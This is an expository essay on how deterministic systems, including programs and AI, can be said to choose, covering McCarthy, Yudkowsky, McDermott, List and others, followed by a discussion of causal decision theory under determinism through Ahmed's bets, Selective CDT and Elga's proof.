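Several computer scientists and philosophers have looked at how a system arrives at its action, since being hard to predict is not what makes an action a choice.

### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) proposed a deliberately minimal theory of deterministic choice in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. He divides a deciding system into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and what would result from each. The second picks the action whose result the system prefers and carries it out. Both parts can be deterministic.

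McCarthy writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that action a would produce in situation s. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, he needs two formulas:

(1) Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

(2) Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The actor does whichever action Choose selects (formula 1). Choose selects a1 if the actor prefers the result of a1 to the result of a2, and a2 otherwise (formula 2).

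McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he is richer. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million, so he prefers the result of A1. Choose therefore selects A1 by formula (2), and John does A1 by formula (1), with no step depending on chance.

John never ends up with $1 million, but that figure is still one of the causes of what he does. If the listed result of A2 had been $3 million, he would have done A2. McCarthy calls the list of results a non-deterministic theory because it gives the consequences of each action without determining which action will occur. The deterministic process uses this theory as a tool. The entries don't have to describe whole worlds, and John's list contains only two amounts of money.

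On this theory, a system that reacts directly to its situation does not choose. McCarthy thinks that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly isn't comparing the consequences of catching it and leaving it alone. Blinking also protects the eyes without any comparison, but a person makes a choice when they weigh the danger to their eyes in deciding whether to push through thorny bushes. People often practise a skill so that they can stop comparing and respond at once.

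McCarthy also suggested a test of whether apes choose. An ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf, and six baffles then deflect the prize towards the ape or towards a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. An ape that had trained on 32 of them might have memorised which way to push the lever for each. If it also succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was working out where the prize would go.

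### Identical moves from a table

A typical program for noughts and crosses looks ahead at what would follow from each move and picks the best. But the game has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer could instead write a program that looks up the right move for each position in a table. The two programs would play identical games, but McCarthy counts only the first as choosing. Whether a system chooses therefore depends on its internal structure as well as its behaviour.

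The difference shows when the payoffs change. Suppose the players agree that whoever gets three in a row now loses. Someone only has to reverse the first program's scores for winning and losing, and the same search will find good moves for the new game. The second program's table still contains the old moves, so if it has two noughts in a row and the third square is free, it will complete the row and lose.

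A programmer could add a second table for the reversed game and a switch between the two. This program would pass the test just described, but it would fail if the players introduced a bonus for holding the centre square, because a table covers only the payoffs its author foresaw. Changing the payoffs is therefore a good way to learn about a system's structure, although no single change is conclusive.

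Someone also has to fill in the table, usually by comparing moves. Those comparisons took place earlier and in a different system. A chess player who plays ten opening moves she memorized from a book is in a similar situation. She chose to play that opening, but she doesn't compare alternatives to the seventh move when she makes it.

### What an automaton can do

The first part of McCarthy's mechanism needs a list of possible actions, but determinism seems to leave only one. McCarthy and Hayes had already addressed this problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", and this required an exact definition of "can".

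"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" represents the world as a system of automata, simple machines that send one another signals. An automaton's present state and the signals it receives fix its next state. Suppose we cut automaton p's output lines and feed in signals from outside. Then p can bring about a condition π in situation s, written can(p, π, s), if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make π true.

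Their example has three automata, all starting in state 0:

- Automaton 1 sends the signal 2 while its state is 0 and the signal 1 afterwards. Its state goes up by one at every step.
- Automaton 2 adds to its own state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 sends the signal 0 as long as its state is 0, and its state never leaves 0. In any other state it would send 1.

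The table shows the first step.

| | Signal from 1 | Signal from 3 | New state of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System left alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside signal replaces automaton 1's | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside signal replaces automaton 3's | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 4 |

Without interference, automaton 2 goes through the states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. Automaton 1 can put it in state 1 by sending 1 as its first signal. Automaton 3 cannot, because automaton 1 still sends 2 at the first step and the total only grows after that. So even in a deterministic system, what an automaton will never do differs from what it cannot do. In the same sense, the woman with the job offer can either accept or decline, while the man in van Inwagen's room cannot leave by the locked door.

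McCarthy and Hayes think a machine that decides by reasoning should use this "can". The machine has not yet computed what it will do, so it is appropriate for it to consider every result that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

What a person can do in this sense depends on where one makes the cut. If the cut is at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If the cut is where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If the cut is between his will and the rest of his brain, what he can do also depends on what he knows, so he can't dial the President's secret number, although he could dial those digits if someone told him what they were. One could narrow the notion until he can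 do only what he actually does, but then the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that people use several of these notions and that none is the correct one.

The definition also depends on how one divides the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a meeting and treats all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another. They answer that few systems can be divided into parts that exchange only a few signals, so when one such division exists, a second is very unlikely. The Martian's division also stops making sense when the meeting ends and each head leaves with its own body. This is a good reason to treat people as separate agents, but it doesn't settle how to divide a single person into parts.

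### "Could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains "could" in terms of what a planning program keeps track of. A simple planner starts from the present state and collects every state it can find a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco, and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable" too, without having to go to either city.

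The planner's own actions have to carry this label from the start, or it would have nothing to search. A person can break the window because throwing a rock is one of his actions and would break it. Yudkowsky thinks we experience such a label as the feeling that we could do something. People who hear that the world is deterministic take it to mean that every action but one should lose its label, but their own planning labels more than one.

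Yudkowsky reads "I could do X" as short for "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted". In this sense, a man at the edge of a cliff could jump even if, given his brain, he will never want to and it is physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" of probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which does not mean that the speaker could have one whenever he wanted.

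One reader objected that this makes a person's options depend on the efficiency of the search. A good chess program discards some moves without examining them in detail, and it would be odd if a faster method gave it fewer options. The automaton definition avoids this problem, because what a system can do does not depend on whether anything has calculated it. The two accounts are compatible, since the automaton definition determines which options are available and Yudkowsky's labels record what the system has found so far. McCarthy notes that people also rule out actions with obviously bad consequences early on, and then say things like "I could do that, but I really can't".

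The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls systems of this kind choice machines. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he counts human beings among them and argues that choices can exist in a deterministic universe without any exception to its laws. McCarthy reports that Drescher had earlier contrasted a system whose rules link situations directly to actions with one that predicts results and assigns values to them. McCarthy thought Drescher's notion of a choice system matched his own theory quite well.

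### The robot and the bomb

A planner that predicts the results of its actions is itself part of the world it predicts. The computer scientist Drew McDermott based an account of free will on this fact in his book *Mind and Mechanism*. *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (Stenberg, 2005) examines the book.

McDermott imagines a robot in a room with a bomb whose fuse is burning. The robot's model of the world includes a symbol, R, for the robot itself. The robot has no plans to leave, so the model predicts that R will be destroyed. This prediction triggers a standing order to discard any plan that leads to damage and find another, and the robot leaves the room.

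An onlooker sees an ordinary causal chain from perception to prediction to a change of plan. But the robot can't include the whole chain in its prediction, because what it will do depends on the prediction it is still making. A complete model of the robot would have to include a model of that model, and so on without end. The robot must therefore leave its own decision out of its forecast and predict what would happen under each plan. McDermott concludes that a system has free will if and only if it decides using causal models in which the symbols for itself are "marked as exempt from causality". He calls the robot's belief that it is exempt an illusion, because its decisions have causes like everything else.

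Stenberg points out that the robot has a choice only if some of its plans lead to different outcomes. If someone throws the robot out of an aeroplane without a parachute, nothing it can do will change the result, so it has nothing to decide.

His main objection is that the robot could predict its own decision by approximations. It might model a simpler robot, R0, that sees the bomb, predicts its own destruction and leaves. For more accuracy, it could model R1, which models R0, or R2, which models R1. None of these is an exact copy, but they all leave the room, so the real robot can correctly predict that it will leave too. The method is less reliable in Newcomb's problem, where one extra layer of modelling reverses the answer. R0 reasons that both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it takes both. R1 sees that the predictor would have foreseen this and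 left the opaque box empty, so it takes only the opaque box.

Stenberg is right that a system can sometimes forecast its own decision. But in the bomb case the forecast depends on R0, which compares staying with leaving without forecasting its own decision. If every robot in the series waited for a forecast, none would leave. So some robot has to compare the options without using the result of that comparison as a premise.

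McDermott's word "exempt" is also stronger than the example requires. The robot has to leave its decision blank in the model, but it doesn't have to believe that the decision has no causes. It could hold the general belief that everything it does has causes and still compare plans in the same way, as Kapitan's determinist can.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) use this period before the answer is known to explain why decisions feel free. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nothing has it. But they define the *exercise* of free will as choosing whichever option one believes has the greatest utility, which a deterministic robot can do. Computation takes time, and until the robot finishes, it knows that it has options but not which one it will take. Blum and Blum disagree with Lloyd that the feeling of freedom comes from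 unpredictability, and attribute it instead to recognising that there are options and that picking one will take further thought.

They also describe a robot whose deliberation is not autonomous. An engineer gives it a processor whose signals outweigh all others, so that an outside operator can stop it from doing what it otherwise would. The robot may still compare its options, but the comparison no longer controls the action. McCarthy's first formula excludes this case because it requires the action that occurs to be the one that Choose selects.

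### List's three conditions

McCarthy identifies choosing by looking inside the system. The philosopher Christian List starts from how people explain what a system does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
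- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

List points out that judges already rely on such distinctions. They treat a premeditated crime as an exercise of free will, but not an injury that someone causes while sleepwalking.

List tests the third condition with two counterfactuals. A committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to whether she raises her arm if she would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her brain does less well on this test, because if a few neurons had fired differently but she had still intended to vote yes, she would still have raised her arm.

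The second condition seems the hardest for a deterministic machine to meet. List replies in a 2024 draft that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a system is in exact state 1 or exact state 2, and both count as "undecided" in a coarser description. In state 1 the system always goes on to turn left, and in state 2 it always goes on to turn right. Only one future is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given only that the system is undecided. List argues that the coarser level is the right one for questions about agents, because explanations at that level refer to beliefs, options and choices. Economists who explain what a shopper bought, for example, assume that she could have bought other things, and they do so without examining the exact state of her brain.

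The example of Greedy John is a problem for this argument. A description of John's beliefs and preferences is already at the level of agency, and it implies that he will do A1. Two possibilities remain only if the description leaves out his preferences. List accepts that choices can be predictable. He chooses a non-alcoholic drink every time he goes to a bar, and his friends know he will, but he insists that the choice is his and that he has the capacity to choose otherwise. Here the alternatives seem to be the drinks he could order if he preferred them, as on the automaton account, whether or not his mental state leaves the order open.

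List concludes that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people tend to expect. He would attribute it to the whole AI system, just as people attribute free will to a person and not to her brain. He compares AI systems with corporations, which economists also explain as agents that choose between options. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Frank Martela has since argued that two agents built on language models meet all three conditions.

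### Whether the criterion is too cheap

McCarthy's theory applies to very simple programs. He disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that free will requires complexity, and suggests that greedy John may be about as simple as a chooser can be. Many people will feel that the word "choice" has lost its meaning if a few lines of code are enough. McCarthy invites readers who object to calling this free will to call it imitation free will.

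In a 2024 draft, List tries to exclude such programs. He points out that one could describe a chess computer simply as a function that takes each position to the next, without mentioning options or choice. Since we don't need to view the computer as an agent to explain it, he denies that it has free will. He says the same of the thermostat, which one could describe as "believing" that the room is too cold.

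McCarthy would agree about the thermostat, which follows a fixed rule and compares nothing, but he would disagree about chess, where he seems to have the better argument. In the noughts-and-crosses example, a function from positions to moves describes the lookup program and the comparing program equally well under the normal rules, so it omits what makes them respond differently when the payoffs change. For full chess, nobody could write out the function position by position. One would have to specify it as "the move with the highest score", and List concedes in a footnote that this may not really eliminate the language of choice. List's final version requires only good explanatory reasons, and there are good reasons to explain the chess program's moves by the scores it compares.

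A more radical worry is that any object might count as running any program. Stenberg quotes the philosopher John Searle's claim that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. If so, the wall is also running greedy John. McDermott replies that the match must also hold for inputs the system did not receive. If someone raised the payoff for A2 from $1 million to $3 million and left the other at $2 million, a system that really ran the program would switch to A2. Nobody can set payoffs in the wall, and the slightest disturbance would destroy the pattern.

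The criterion is easy to meet, but it excludes walls, thermostats, lookup tables and reflexes. It includes many programs that nobody cares about, which is acceptable if choosing is a common ability that comes in very simple forms. Adding is such an ability, since a pocket calculator really does add, although it understands nothing about numbers.

### Whether represented alternatives are real

A determinist can object that John's second option exists only in his head, since the past and the laws of nature meant he was never going to end up with $1 million. *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019), a post on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, makes a similar complaint about List. It argues that if the outcome of a choice between an Android phone and an Apple phone isn't preordained, then that is libertarian free will, which requires determinism to be false.

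This is a fair criticism of anyone who says without qualification that the outcome is open. List means that it is open at the level of agency, which is compatible with its being fixed at a lower level of description. McCarthy and Yudkowsky do not need the outcome to be open even in that sense. They accept that only one action can occur and claim that the system chose it by comparing it with others.

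One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that on this account Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. But a chess program represents possible moves and ranks them, and changing the ranking changes the move it makes. Nothing in Mars represents or ranks other positions, so there is no ranking to change that would move the planet.

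Greedy John's deliberation affects which sum he gets, because if he didn't compare the two, he would have no reason to end up with the larger one. Chrysippus gave the same reason against the idle argument. Another reader compared a determined deliberator to a child who thinks he is steering a video game that is playing itself. The comparison fails because the child's character would do the same if he put the controls down.

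Some people may hold that nobody chooses unless the same past and laws allow either action. By that standard no deterministic system chooses, however it works inside, and McCarthy's theory gives them no reason to change their minds. But it is hard to see how this openness would make an action more of a choice. If John sometimes took $1 million with exactly the same beliefs and preferences, his action would depend less on his comparison. Yudkowsky says that someone who decided randomly could scarcely be said to be in control.

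### From a good explanation to a real capacity

A separate objection to List's method is that an explanation can be useful, or even the only one available, without being true. Whether people need it may also depend on how clever they are. A program passes the test in the 2024 draft if nobody can explain its behaviour except by treating it as an agent, but it fails once a researcher finds a simple description of its circuits, even though the program hasn't changed.

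List's 2025 revision deals with part of this objection. He says that a good explanation can be evidence of a capacity without constituting it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because theories that include it explain so much. On this reading, the researcher's discovery would not remove the program's free will, but it might remove the evidence for it.

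If explanation is only evidence, however, it must be evidence of some further fact. List's third condition suggests that this fact might be that the system's goals make a difference to its actions. Whether they do doesn't depend on who is explaining the system, and one can find out by changing the goals and watching what happens. This criterion is close to McCarthy's mechanism, and it gives the chess program a better claim to choose than List allowed in his draft. The explanatory test is most useful for systems whose inner workings are too complicated to read.

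### Consciousness and responsibility

A system can choose in McCarthy's sense without being conscious, and he says that chess programs are not conscious of their free will. He treats knowing that one has choices, and being able to report them, as further abilities that need more structure. Blum and Blum connect the feeling of free will with consciousness, but in their model a thought is conscious when the system broadcasts it to all its processors. None of these theories establishes whether such a broadcast would feel like anything.

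Ordinary judgements about free will may depend on whether the agent is conscious. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. This is evidence about how people use the words "free will", and it suggests that applying them to an unconscious program could mislead people. It does not show that such a program fails to compare its options.

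Moral responsibility requires more than choosing. McCarthy leaves praise and blame out of his theory because they need further ideas, such as good and bad outcomes. He observes that his criterion is essentially the same as an old legal test of insanity, which asks whether the accused could understand the nature and consequences of his acts. But someone with schizophrenia may kill a man he believes is a CIA agent. Even if he compared his options and acted on the result, a court can find him not guilty because the illness produced the belief he acted on.

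List likewise treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Other animals may have free will in his sense, but he thinks they arguably lack this capacity. According to the critique of his view, developers could use talk of free will to shift blame onto their systems, but nothing in List's account would justify that. If a trading program compares two trades and picks the one that ruins a pension fund, it has made a choice in McCarthy's sense, but the people who built it and set its goals may be just as much to blame as if it had looked the trade up in a table.

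## What a deterministic agent should hold fixed when comparing actions

Greedy John's list has an entry for the action he will not take. To fill it in, someone has to work out what would happen if he took that action, which determinism makes awkward. Suppose the woman with the job offer is going to accept. Under determinism, the actual past and laws of nature together entail that she accepts, so anyone who compares accepting with declining has to consider a possible world with a different past or different laws.

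Someone considering a job offer can hold fixed either the past or the laws of nature, and it hardly matters which. Her salary would be the same whether a neuron had broken a law of nature this morning or a few particles had been somewhere else in 1900. But Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet in which it matters a great deal, and causal decision theory (CDT) seems to recommend the losing side.

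### Changing the laws or changing the past

David Lewis proposed holding the past fixed and allowing a small breach of the laws. In Ahmed's illustration, Richard Nixon does not press a button on his washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had, Lewis considers worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before that moment. Then a small "miracle" occurs, perhaps a neuron firing in Nixon's brain that did not fire in our world, and he presses the button. From then on everything follows our laws, and an hour later his clothes are ready. The miracle breaks our laws but not those of the imagined world, which allow the exception.

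Causal decision theorists usually adopt Lewis's rule because it separates an action's effects from its causes. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, borrows an example of a man who stands at the edge of a roof and steps back. One onlooker says that he would have died if he had jumped. Another says that he would have lived, because he isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net. Either remark can be true in the right conversation. But someone deciding whether to jump should rely on the first, since jumping does not cause a net to appear.

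The philosopher Cian Dorr prefers to hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. On his view, if Nixon had pressed the button, the world would have been microscopically different throughout its history, but the history people notice would have been much the same. Dorr supports this with the example of Frank, who has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. On Lewis's rule, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, the law would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

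### Ahmed's bet on the past

Suzie has to choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on a particular day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand now. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. She is certain of determinism but doesn't know which bet she will take.

| | P is true | P is false |
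|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does can affect what the world was like in 10 million BC. On Lewis's rule, P would therefore have the same truth value whichever bet she took. If p is her credence in P, CDT gives:

Bet 1: 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: 1p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 better whatever p is. But Suzie knows that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, so she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. CDT prefers Bet 1 only because it gives weight to two outcomes, winning $10 and losing $10, that she knows will not occur.

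Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could take a dollar from anyone who raised a hand, as often as they would play. He also argues that Bet 1 is in effect a bet against the laws of nature. In the worlds Suzie considers under Lewis's rule, she wins the $10 only if a miracle makes her raise her hand. So Bet 1 has the payoffs of a bet at 10 to 1 that something will break the laws in the next five minutes, and Suzie is certain that nothing will.

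The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causal decision theorists willingly take both boxes. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked about the bets, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT does not really recommend Bet 1. They could not easily dismiss the case as science fiction, because believing in determinism is much less eccentric than believing in a perfect predictor.

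One answer is to cross out the two impossible outcomes, which leaves a choice between losing $1 and gaining $1. Ahmed replies that CDT in its usual form does not allow this. Until Suzie knows what she will do, she gives P some probability, and on Lewis's rule that is also the probability that she would win $10 if she took Bet 1.

### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's companion case, an agent is almost certain that a deterministic theory, L, states the laws of nature. She can affirm L and win $1 if it is true, or deny L and win $1 if it is false. She can't influence whether L is true, so it seems obvious that she should affirm it.

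CDT with Lewis's rule gives a different answer. Suppose she is 95% confident in L, with 60% on L being true and her affirming it, and 35% on L being true and her denying it. In the remaining 5%, L is false and would be false whatever she did.

| | Probability | Would she win by affirming? | Would she win by denying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| L is true and she denies it | 35% | No | No |
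| L is false | 5% | No | Yes |

In the top row she affirms L and wins. If she had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and she would still have won. In the middle row she denies L and loses. Affirming it would have taken a miracle, so L would have been false and she would still have lost. CDT therefore values affirming at $0.60 and denying at $0.65, and recommends denying a theory that she thinks is 95% likely to be true. McNamara shows that CDT ranks denying at least as high as affirming, however confident she is in L.

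Both cases count against Lewis's rule, and Dorr's rule gives the intuitive answer in each. If Suzie had raised her hand, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been different and P would have been false. L stays true whether the agent affirms or denies it.

But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, constructs a bet that raises the same problem for Dorr's rule. The options and payoffs are like Suzie's, but the bet is on a new proposition, Q: that the laws, together with the state the *actual* world was in at noon yesterday, determine that she does not raise her hand. P and Q differ only in how they apply to imagined worlds. P combines the actual laws with the imagined world's past, whereas Q combines the actual past with the imagined world's laws. Since Dorr's rule keeps the laws the same, Q would have the same truth value whatever she did. By that rule, raising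 her hand is again $9 better, even though it is again certain to lose her $1.

### Pruss's undefined value

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argued in 2010 that determinism leaves a causal deliberator with nothing to compare. He imagines an adviser, Fred, who knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Let K be all that Fred knows, and let V be how well things go for you. If you are choosing between A and B, Fred expects the following from each:

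U(AK) = E[V | A and K]

U(BK) = E[V | B and K]

Ideally, you would choose the option Fred would be more pleased to hear about. Since you don't know K, you have to estimate which of the two values is higher.

If determinism is true, however, K includes enough about the past to rule out one of the options, say B. No possible situation then includes both B and K (Pruss sets miracles aside), and an expected value given an impossible condition is undefined. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, because one of the two values she is trying to estimate doesn't exist. He adds that if people can choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, determinism must be false.

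Pruss has found a problem for some versions of CDT. McNamara quotes a similar point from Brian Hedden, that if the states in a decision problem can include anything the agent does not affect, some of them will be inconsistent with some of her options, and those options will have no defined utility.

But an agent can use states less detailed than K. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", each of which is compatible with either option. The value of having an umbrella in the rain is well defined even if the past determines that she will leave it at home. Lewis avoids the problem differently, by using states that consist of counterfactuals. "If I accepted, I would earn more" and "if I declined, I would have more free time" can both be true in a world where the woman accepts. He can give a value to declining because he allows the small miracle that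 Pruss sets aside.

So Pruss's argument shows that determinists cannot evaluate every option while holding fixed everything beyond their influence, but not that they cannot deliberate. Lewis's rule allows the laws to differ from the actual ones, which gives a value to every cell in Suzie's table, including the two that should not count.

### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson remove those two cells. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent ignores any outcome that she is certain would break the actual laws, and then applies CDT to the rest. She evaluates an option A in three steps:

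1. Identify the states in which doing A would break the laws. Let D be the proposition that one of these states is actual.
2. Replace her credence in each state K with her credence in K given that D is false, C(K | not D).
3. Calculate the expected value with these new credences:

EV(A) = Σ C(K | not D) × U(outcome of A given K)

If P is true, the past and the laws determine that Suzie takes Bet 2, so she could take Bet 1 only by breaking a law. When she evaluates Bet 1 she therefore ignores the state in which P is true, and when she evaluates Bet 2 she ignores the state in which P is false:

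Bet 1: C(not P | not P) × (−1) = 1 × (−1) = −1

Bet 2: C(P | P) × 1 = 1 × 1 = 1

She takes Bet 2 and wins her dollar. Standard CDT cannot get this result by lowering the probability of P, because that would remove a whole column of the table instead of a single cell.

Sandgren and Williamson argue that betting in the hope of a lawless win is wishful thinking. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the past determines that she does not bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, even though she can only lose $10 if she bets.

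Sandgren and Williamson argue that their proposal differs from evidential decision theory (EDT), although an agent following either would avoid the bet that is bad news. They exclude an outcome because the agent believes it would break a law of nature, not because her action is evidence against it. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, she doesn't know that any particular outcome would break a law, so she counts all four and takes both boxes.

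The theory is least satisfying when the agent is nearly certain. Suppose Suzie is 99% confident that she is determined to take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle whether she needs certainty, high confidence, or knowledge before she may ignore an outcome. If the theory requires certainty, she should switch back to Bet 1 when her confidence drops from 100% to 99%. Assuming that each bet goes with the expected truth value of P 99% of the time, people who take Bet 1 lose 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = $0.89 on average. With a lower threshold, the same sudden switch would happen at a lower level of confidence. This problem matters because hardly anyone who believes in determinism is certain of it.

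### Whether Suzie has a real choice

Other defenders of CDT argue that it doesn't give Suzie bad advice, because she has no decision to make. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that a consistent agent facing a perfect predictor cannot think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that the same reasoning would apply whenever determinism is true, so a determinist could never decide anything. Sobel's claim is close to van Inwagen's, and deliberation-compatibilists reject it for the same reasons.

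James Joyce replies to Ahmed more carefully in a 2016 review that Sandgren and Williamson quote. He writes that if Alice faces one of these bets, she could not have done otherwise, whatever she does, and so could not have done better. But he makes this depend on how the problem is described. When each state entails a single action, the agent is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". The person with the umbrella avoids this by leaving determinism out of her states. Suzie can't, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines. According to McNamara, Joyce has stressed that people who are certain of determinism can still see themselves as free in general.

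Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about P should mean that Suzie no longer chooses. She could certainly choose whether to raise her hand if no money depended on P, and offering her the money does not take that ability away. She also seems to meet Pereboom's conditions for rational deliberation, because she doesn't know which bet she will take and can believe that she would take whichever one she judged better.

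They also describe a case with three options, in which each state rules out only one of them:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent still has two options in every state, so Joyce's argument gives no reason to deny that the agent has a choice. If the states are equally likely, the ordinary causal calculation gives A a value of about 33 and the others about 7. But the agent cannot get the 100, and anyone who does A gets nothing. The selective theory gives A a value of 0 and both B and C a value of 10.

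Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, takes the important part of Joyce's reply to be the narrower claim that the usual argument for taking both boxes does not carry over to cases like Suzie's. That may be right, and if so, CDT would not have to recommend Bet 1, but this would not explain why she should take Bet 2.

A causal decision theorist could also accept that people whose actions are determined do not choose. Ahmed answers with a version based on chance. Bet 1 now wins $3 if some proposition about the past is true and loses $1 if not, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $3 if not. Suppose the proposition is 20% likely to be true given Bet 1 and 80% likely given Bet 2. Then Bet 1 loses 20 cents on average and Bet 2 gains 20 cents, but CDT still prefers Bet 1. This version is less persuasive than the original, because nobody is certain to lose and a causal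 decision theorist can treat it as another Newcomb problem.

### Elga's proof

Elga proves that no rule for counterfactuals can deliver everything a causal decision theorist wants. His proof covers every theory on which an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. CDT and EDT are both theories of this kind, but they differ in how they interpret the supposition.

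He uses two problems in which the agent has the same credences and can either raise her hand or not. In one, raising it affirms a deterministic theory D that she thinks is probably true, and not raising it denies D. She cares only about being right, so she should raise it.

The other is a Newcomb problem about the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if she does not raise her hand. She cannot influence whether H is true, so by the argument for taking both boxes, she should not raise her hand.

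The proof compares two probabilities. Let a be the probability that D is true, supposing she raises her hand, and let n be the probability that D is false, supposing she does not.

- To recommend affirming D, a theory needs a to be greater than n.
- To recommend collecting the bonus however large the prize is, it needs H to be no more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she does not.
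- If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. So H is at least as probable as a if she raises it.
- If H is true and she does not raise her hand, D must be false. So H is at most as probable as n if she does not.

The last three points imply that a is no greater than n, which contradicts the first. Elga thinks one could viably give up either verdict or the assumption about how to value options, but he sees significant drawbacks to each and does not pick one. Selective CDT gives up the verdict about the bonus, and Elga notes that its inventors do not intend it to handle bets on the laws without further help.

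### Rival repairs

Kment evaluates an option by how good the outcome would be given all the facts that the agent's decision does not affect, including the laws, and on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts. He rejects the idea that an option's value depends on how likely it is to cause good outcomes. As a result, an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that unaffected facts determine her action, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the two assessments, weighted by her confidence in each assumption. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she uses EDT and takes Bet 2. If her confidence fell to 99%, averaging would avoid the sudden switch that the selective theory produces.

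The drawback appears in Newcomb's problem. If a convinced determinist should follow EDT, she should apparently take only the opaque box, while someone who believes in chance may have reason to take both. Kment accepts that he disagrees with orthodox CDT about some Newcomb cases, and he restricts the principle that an agent should prefer an option that does better in every state.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT by questioning how Elga uses his proof. Fusco treats the laws as an excellent predictor, so, as in Death in Damascus, leaning towards an action can change which option looks best. Suppose a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go there. If you are 75% confident that she predicted you would stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Leaning further towards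 staying makes you more confident that she predicted it, which makes staying look even better.

Elga's two problems offer different prizes, so an agent who starts with the same credences in both may have different ones by the time she acts. Fusco concludes that Elga's proof rules out choosing both ways only if the agent's *final* credences are the same. If someone offers both problems at once, the combined prizes create a new problem, in which CDT need not favour keeping the hand down.

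This is a fair reply to the proof, but it is weaker than it looks. Fusco argues only that it is permissible for the agent's credences to move towards affirming D, whereas Elga thought she was rationally required to affirm it. The reply also does not help with Suzie's bet, where Bet 1 is better by $9 under CDT at every value of p.

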